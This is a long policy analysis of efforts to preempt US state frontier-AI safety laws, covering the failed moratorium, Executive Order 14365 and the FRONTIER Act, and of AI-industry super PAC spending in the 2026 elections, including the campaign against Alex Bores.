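The most common argument for overriding state AI laws is that their rules conflict. In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that sells hiring software or a chatbot in every state could face many different obligations.

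The argument is weaker for frontier developers. New York copied most of its law from California, and a company can meet both states' reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Far fewer than 131 laws concern catastrophic risk, so the count is a poor measure of the burden of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the gain from overriding only the few that deal with frontier models.

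Supporters of preemption also argue that startups can't afford to follow different rules in each state. The argument is plausible for laws on the use of AI, but few startups earn enough to be subject to the main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

The third argument is that it is too risky to let states clutter the rules for an industry that is competing with Chinese companies. Trump has said this, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Lehane had made a similar argument to Newsom. The argument is weak against SB 53, which mostly wrote existing practice into law and is unlikely to cause much delay. It would be stronger against a rule that delayed American models but not Chinese ones.

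OpenAI's argument that federal agencies have expertise states lack is stronger, but it supports preemption only if Congress gives those agencies rules to enforce. Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described state legislators as a "backstop" for when Congress stalled.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI, and it created no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

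The budget bill appealed to supporters of the moratorium because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. But Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

Several large developers supported the moratorium, though mostly out of public view. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. Google and OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption in March. OpenAI suggested that companies work voluntarily with a federal agency in return for relief from state laws. Its proposal differed from a ten-year ban but would have had a similar result, with no state rules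 and no binding federal ones.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* in June that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was changing, and proposed a federal transparency law instead. He was willing to let such a law replace state laws. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the other developers about what Congress should require before it overrode the states.

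The opposition in the states came from both parties. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. Child-safety groups feared it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation. Conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon saw the moratorium as a favour to large technology companies.

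These groups shared little except state laws or powers they did not want to lose. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was important because she shared the concerns of several of them. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. But the exceptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics argued that companies could use this phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She withdrew from the deal a day later and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

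On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The result exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters of preemption had little to gain from a losing vote, and even Cruz voted for removal.

The moratorium probably failed more because of its breadth than because of concern about frontier models. It threatened so many kinds of law that governors, parents' groups and musicians had a reason to work together. Most of them would have much less reason to object to a proposal that affected only laws on catastrophic risk, and the later House bills moved in that direction.

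### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. On 17 November, news outlets reported that they were considering adding preemption to the defence bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so opponents of preemption would have found it hard to vote against the bill. Many of the groups that had fought the moratorium objected again, and negotiators left preemption out of the final text.

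Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order:

- told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- told the Commerce Department to list the state laws that it considered a problem
- barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme, and threatened other grants.

The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. This exception addressed the concerns of some of the groups that had defeated the moratorium, but it did nothing for supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

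An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. To block one, the administration would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Since Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, SB 53 had little to conflict with. The administration could instead argue that California was interfering with interstate commerce or forcing companies to speak, but it might lose, and the law would normally stay in force while the court considered the case.

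The threat to withhold funding was potentially more useful to the administration than lawsuits, because states can lose money long before a court rules. But Congress had already set the terms of many grants, and a state could sue if the administration added others. ABC News reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the order.

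### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework would also have barred states from penalising developers when other people used their models to break the law. States could still have enforced general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual images of children.

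The framework proposed that Congress pass laws on child safety, intellectual property and free speech. These proposals might have won over parents' groups and artists, but they would not have replaced California's and New York's requirements for frontier developers. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework the day it was released but warned that an "overly restrictive approach" could lead to legal challenges.

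The first serious offer to supporters of frontier regulation came from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the legal research institute LawAI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had helped motivate her. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

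The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while states could still regulate how people used AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an explanatory document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules but not their own states' versions.

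The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft included many of the safety provisions in the state laws it would have replaced, with changes to the definition of an incident and the penalties. Developers would therefore have accepted federal versions of duties they mostly had already, and states would have lost the power to add to them.

The draft would have stopped states from writing stricter rules for three years, which matters a great deal to an incremental strategy. In 2024, Anthropic had expected that such rules might become useful during roughly that period. Carson said the bill turned the "current floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling". His group had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation.

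The draft satisfied few people. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption of state laws. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, promised a separate Democratic plan by the end of the year. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, supported preemption but preferred to wait for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also listed industry groups among the opponents, even though the draft offered three years without new state rules.

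### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new bill had a much narrower preemption clause and stronger duties than the draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would regulate companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and place more requirements on those that spend the most.

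| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

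The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found that the risk was imminent. The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order after again finding that the risk was imminent. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

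The FRONTIER Act included several important provisions that supporters of state laws had failed to keep, including the annual audits that California and New York had both dropped. It would also make developers report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, as the July version of SB 53 would have done. Its emergency orders resemble the release bans that Newsom vetoed and Hochul removed, but they would apply only to an imminent risk and only if the Secretary chose to act.

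One of the bill's weaknesses is that federal officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. A startup with heavy investment but almost no revenue would also avoid the main duties, much as it can under the amended RAISE Act.

The bill would give developers some protection as well as new duties. Its emergency procedure, which includes a hearing and court review, would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Before the bill was introduced, LawAI had argued that government action against AI companies without due process, under laws not designed for frontier models, was a serious problem. A company that shared this concern might have a reason to support the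 bill even without preemption.

### What the July clause would have overridden

The July bill stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said in its *Section-by-Section Summary* that the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI systems, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws to AI companies.

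The clause was narrower than the one in the June draft, but it had no three-year limit. California would have permanently lost the power to require more detailed safety frameworks, and New York's new office could not have added its own disclosure rules. The clause would also have blocked the state audits proposed in New York's RAISE Act 2.0.

Some parts of the state laws might have survived, such as SB 53's whistleblower protections, which don't clearly fall into any of the three areas. Read literally, the clause might even have let a state ban the release of a dangerous model but stopped the state from requiring the developer to publish the model's test results. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that result, and courts would probably have had to decide what the clause covered.

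The narrower clause won some support. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a technology and consumer rights group, now backed the bill because it preserved states' powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. In a collection of endorsements her office published in late July, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the sponsors for adding "new teeth".

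CCIA was not among the nine organisations in that collection, though this does not prove that it opposed the bill. The published support came from policy experts and organisations, so it is not evidence that developers had accepted audits and emergency orders in exchange for preemption. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they preferred national rules, which is much easier than agreeing to a particular bargain. Amodei set out his own proposal for federal legislation in November.

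### The change of 19 November

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. The change came shortly after the elections, with Democrats about to take control of the House, and it addressed the main objection of the bill's critics on the left.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text, and the wording will matter. New York, for example, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports but has no special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. If a court had to compare whole laws, it might find New York's weaker than the federal one and strike it down, including the deadline. Comparing individual provisions would be more favourable to the states. The bill also needs to specify who decides whether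 a state law is "more protective".

The new clause gives the industry less reason to support the bill. A developer would have to meet the federal requirements and could still face stricter ones in California or New York. It would gain a common minimum standard and a fair procedure for emergency orders, but not the single set of rules that OpenAI and the trade associations asked for. Republicans such as Scalise, who wanted to prevent "bad local policies", would also get less from the bill. Trahan has probably made Democrats more likely to support the bill and a Republican president less likely to sign it.

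LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again to revive it.

### The Senate's offer

Senate negotiators have considered even stronger duties in exchange for preemption. Reuters reported in September 2026 that they were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, according to a summary of the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

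A duty of care and a power to stop releases were central to SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed. Cruz is one of the negotiators, even though he had led the Senate effort for a moratorium with no federal duties 14 months earlier. The others are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. With both of them involved, the bill could have a better chance of getting 60 votes than a proposal from one party.

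The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Because no text had been published, it was also unclear whether the bill would override only frontier laws or a much wider range of state rules. The Reuters report named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered, but that does not mean any of them had accepted the terms.

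### How state legislators responded

The threat of preemption does not seem to have discouraged most states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a frontier bill that went further than California's by requiring independent audits. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

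The bills were often narrower than earlier ones. The Associated Press traced the change to governors, who had vetoed or otherwise stopped broader bills because they considered those bills too hard on the industry. Hochul likewise had reasons within New York to want a milder bill, apart from any pressure from Trump.

Republican states may be more vulnerable to pressure from the White House, because a Republican legislator has more to lose from a dispute with Trump than a Democrat such as Edly-Allen does. Axios reported in February 2026 that the administration had urged Utah's legislators to drop a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The legislature did not pass it. A bill that never reaches a vote is easy to miss when counting the laws states have passed.

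Because the states kept passing laws, supporters of preemption probably also had to offer more federal regulation in return. In June 2025, supporters of a moratorium offered no federal rules. A year later, Obernolte was proposing federal audits, and by September Cruz was negotiating over a power to block models. More capable models and growing public concern also contributed to this change. But if the states had stopped passing laws after the executive order, developers would have had much less reason to accept new federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones.

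## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores and the elections of November 2026

Election spending can make legislators reluctant to regulate AI developers even if preemption doesn't take away the states' power to do so. In November 2025, as the RAISE Act waited for Governor Hochul's signature, a super PAC network called Leading the Future promised to keep the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. Bores narrowly lost a Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

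### The model taken from the crypto industry

A super PAC devoted to one industry can't decide most elections, but it can influence many legislators at once if they believe they might lose their seats by opposing the industry. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, worked this way in 2024. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

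Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". One result can't show how many votes the advertisements changed, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill may not want to risk facing similar ones.

The cheaper part of the super PAC strategy is to back candidates who would win anyway. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this rewards loyal politicians and inflates the super PAC's record. In 2026 Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its spending supported candidates who lost. Brown returned to the Senate in a special election, although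 the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

Those losses came too late to discourage the AI donors. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* reported that the donors were drawing on the crypto industry's success in 2024.

### Who pays for the AI committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

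Public First launched a few months later to counter it. One of its two leaders is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The network supports binding rules for frontier developers and also has a super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is legally separate from both, though news reports often use its name for the whole network.

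The table shows the main known donations. Most of the figures come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spend on AI politics.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Attributed to the two founders |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
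| Anthropic | Public First Action, the nonprofit | $40 million | Company, not to be used on elections |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's super PACs | $1 million | Personal |
| Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor | Support for Bores | About $3.5 million pledged | Personal |

Reporters' frequent description of the contest as one between OpenAI and Anthropic fits neither company well. Brockman and his wife, rather than the company, made the large donation from OpenAI's side. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Anthropic gave a lot of company money, but Sledge reports that it barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

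Even with this condition, Anthropic's money can pay for Public First Action's other work, which lets the group spend more of its unrestricted money on elections. But Carson told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that the network had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million. That would have covered everything Public First spent on Bores. Anthropic therefore strengthened the network without necessarily paying for any of its election advertisements.

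Meta pays for its own committees instead of joining either network. The Nation (2026) lists the Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow and the American Technology Excellence Project among them, in addition to the California super PAC that Meta launched in August 2025. It describes them as part of an AI lobby that floods primaries with ads that don't mention AI. Federal filings do not cover spending on state elections, so the national totals below leave out whatever Meta's committees spent on those elections.

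By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre wants stricter limits on such spending. Its total combines company and personal money and includes donations to both sides, so it indicates the industry's interest in politics rather than its support for light regulation.

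### The attack on Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first major target in November 2025. It promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who it considered to be obstructing AI, as quoted in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It was openly threatening other legislators as well as Bores. Bores said the donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

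Think Big called Bores's legislation "ideological and politically motivated", according to Common Dreams. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, called Bores a "random legislator in New York state" who wanted to slow the industry down and make it lose to China. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, the data company where Bores once worked. Bores said he left over its work on immigration enforcement.

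The network began advertising against Bores in December 2025. It later accepted the weakened RAISE Act but kept campaigning against its sponsor, whose views it called extreme. By then the advertisements could no longer change the bill, only keep Bores out of Congress and warn other legislators.

New York's 12th district was an odd place for the super PAC to campaign against Bores. It covers much of Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country. Its Democratic voters had little reason to trust a group funded by prominent Trump donors, and Bores used the attack to present himself as the candidate AI billionaires feared.

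The attack also brought in money for Bores. Larsen said he had stepped in because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Public First spent more supporting Bores than its rival spent opposing him.

His opponents used this money as a new argument against him. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Vlasto's description fits Larsen, who was an investor, better than Anthropic, whose own donation was not supposed to be spent on elections.

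On 23 June 2026, Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary with about 39 percent of the vote to 35 percent for Bores. Schlossberg came a distant third.

### How much the two sides spent

Published totals for spending on the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because they include different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total.

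| Total | Against Bores | For Bores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million | $8 million from Leading the Future | $19 million from all the super PACs that favour regulation | Rogelberg |
| Over $26 million | $8 million from Leading the Future | Over $18 million from the same kinds of group, about $12 million of it from Public First | Politico |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future only | Public First only | Sledge |

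The first two totals differ by little more than rounding. The third leaves out allied groups such as You Can Push Back, which Larsen funded, and Dream NYC, whose donors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, as Stan reports, the $21.3 million total implies that Public First spent about $13.2 million, which matches the roughly $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Stan's figure for Public First, about $15 million, is harder to reconcile with the others and may include an ally's spending.

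These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent in support of Lasher. With that money included, outside groups spent about $19 million to help Bores and $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores. Spending by the AI groups alone favoured Bores by more than two to one.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher had several advantages unrelated to AI. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who had employed him almost a decade earlier, endorsed him, as did Hochul and Bloomberg. He campaigned on housing, the cost of living and his long experience in Democratic politics. Rogelberg reports that observers had expected him to beat Bores.

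Leading the Future's advertisements may still have affected the result, since $8 million could matter in a race decided by four points. But without the attack, Bores would probably have received much less of the money and attention that made him competitive. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin supports AI regulation and wanted the attack to look like a failure, and most little-known candidates gain some support during a campaign. Still, a rise from single digits to about 35 percent doesn't look like the result of a successful attack.

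Lasher's record makes it even harder to count the result as a victory for the industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said of his own side, "We win either way". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested afterwards that it would not have been crazy for Leading the Future to back Bores instead.

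Bores's defeat was still a loss for supporters of regulation. He is a former computer engineer who had spent more than a year negotiating the details of a frontier AI law, and a co-sponsor doesn't necessarily bring the same knowledge or commitment to Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, said that Public First had wanted to say it had elected a "vocal AI regulation champion". It could not say that about Lasher, because it had spent about $13 million trying to defeat him.

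### From the primaries to November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40 percent of it on Bores's race. They spent modest sums in most other races. Leading the Future had early success in March, when three Republicans it backed did well in primaries in Texas and North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's Democratic primaries two weeks later.

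Leading the Future became much more cautious after the New York primary. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico it was unlikely to run the same kind of negative campaign against another candidate. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

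Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, though Leading the Future may also have been saving money for later elections. It finished with just over $20 million and said, "We are committed to a multi-cycle effort".

Estimates of the AI super PACs' total spending vary with the groups included. White's tracker put it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker, counts $72.3 million by 6 November, of which $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour more regulation. The groups favouring more regulation therefore spent about 60 percent more on candidates than the groups favouring light regulation, which had started the contest.

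Filings don't show everything. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The filings covering the last weeks of the campaign were not due until 3 December, so Gage's totals may rise a little.

### The results by network

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, by Gage's count, and lost all of them. The Democrats Public First supported won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost.

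| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida 25th), and candidates in safe seats | Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
| Public First | Democrats Scott Wiener (California 11th), Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th) and Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th); Republican Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th) and Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |

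Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other losing candidate. News reports put the amount at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) argued in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the industry was supporting Graham to keep an ally in a hostile climate, rather than because she was an outstanding champion of AI.

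The table omits Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican who lost in November. Leading the Future had announced in June that it would spend $600,000 on his primary campaign. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group with similar aims, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The claim that the group lost every competitive race depends on leaving out this one. Leading the Future also got the result it wanted in New York's 12th district, so it did better in these two direct contests with Public First than it did overall.

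Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was elected to the House, where members are considering whether to override California's law. His election is a gain for supporters of frontier regulation, but it is little evidence of what Public First's money achieved, because he was a well-known Democratic state senator running in San Francisco in a good year for Democrats.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had the most striking record. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers and teachers' unions and says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". Democratic campaign veterans run Tomorrow Together. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but this counts Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans. A swing towards the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of the tenth,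 Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

### Whether the money decided who won

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. In an election like that, many Republicans would have lost no matter which groups supported or opposed them. Buckhout, for example, lost in a district recently redrawn to favour Republicans.

Leaving aside Leading the Future's safe seats, the table names 13 candidates backed by the two networks. Party alone correctly predicts 12 of the 13 results, since all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The network behind the candidate predicts the results much less well. Public First's candidates won five of nine races and Leading the Future's won one of four, but almost all of that difference comes from how many Democrats each network chose to back in these races.

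Ricketts, the one Republican who won, isn't clear evidence for Public First either, because Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Several other important races had similar overlaps. In Ohio, the crypto industry and an Elon Musk super PAC helped Husted, and Musk gave more than $400 million across the midterms, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. The AI groups' $79 million, a little over $1 million per seat, was a small part of the campaign spending that voters saw.

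The networks also chose their races, and a group that backs favourites can have a better record than one that spends on hard races, even if its advertisements are less persuasive. To measure the effect of the spending, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates in similar districts with and without the money, or polls taken just before and after the advertisements began. The published results allow neither comparison, so Leading the Future's losses and Public First's wins don't show whether either group's spending worked.

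New York's 12th district avoids one of these difficulties, since every candidate in the primary was a Democrat. But both sides spent heavily there, and the attack on Bores prompted much of the opposing spending. The result may show what happens when two AI factions fight over a candidate, but not how $8 million in attacks would affect a legislator with no outside spending in their defense.

### Whether the campaign deterred other legislators

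Leading the Future's threat could deter other politicians even if Bores won. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". On this view, legislators who regulate AI without the industry's approval should expect to become targets. Public First sends the opposite signal by showing that it will help such legislators.

Some evidence suggests that the threat worked at first. Bores complained that the spending would discourage state and federal legislators from trying to regulate the industry. Little evidence supports the guess that the threat also scared Hochul. As late as September 2026, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argued that neither party was willing to take advantage of voters' distrust of AI companies.

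Most of the evidence since the New York primary suggests that the campaign did not deter politicians. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as a "genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. He had an obvious interest in saying so, as did Carson, who called the defeat a "strategic victory". Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". But Leading the Future's own conduct supports Calvin. If the group believed it had found an effective deterrent, it had good reason to publicise Bores's defeat. Instead, it did not celebrate the result, issued a statement in favour of "strong and smart guardrails", and seems not to have run another attack on that scale.

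Legislators also kept pursuing AI laws. Illinois passed a stricter frontier law than California's with almost no opposition, and Bores and Gounardes proposed a stronger successor to the RAISE Act. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate. He won and said he would continue to pursue AI policy there. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that by November, Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Wilkins's claim about both parties was therefore already too broad, at least for Democrats.

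Deterrence is hard to observe, however. A legislator who decides not to write a bill, or who removes an audit requirement before introducing one, leaves no record. The legislators known for defying the industry are the ones it failed to deter. The threat of such spending may also matter more in ordinary state races, where a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a large share of the advertising and national donors may never hear about the attack.

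Leading the Future's threat to legislators now depends on whether groups that favour regulation will reliably spend against it. Bores received about $19 million from such groups because his race had become a national test. A state senator in Ohio or Georgia can't count on the same help. To protect the next sponsor of a strong bill, Public First and its allies probably have to show that they will also spend on less famous candidates. Leading the Future still has $20 million, enough to oppose several of them.

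### Whether voters noticed AI

The campaign against Bores probably drew more attention to AI than anything else the two networks did. Leading the Future had wanted to discourage politicians from talking about AI safety, but it made a Manhattan primary the best-known AI contest in the country. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Carson said he would welcome another such fight for the same reason.

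Most of the networks' other advertisements can't have had much of this effect. Curi found that they largely avoided AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online advertising campaigns, found that some of Leading the Future's messages contradicted each other. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober, whom the network also supported, as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may help a friendly candidate win, but voters learn nothing about AI policy from them.

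Public opinion had turned against AI for other reasons. People worried about jobs, electricity bills and data centres near their homes, and the newer groups campaigned directly on those worries. The available polls measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March | NBC News poll | 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
| By June | Blue Rose Research survey | AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39 |
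| September | CNN poll | More than 75 percent had fears or concerns about the growth of AI |
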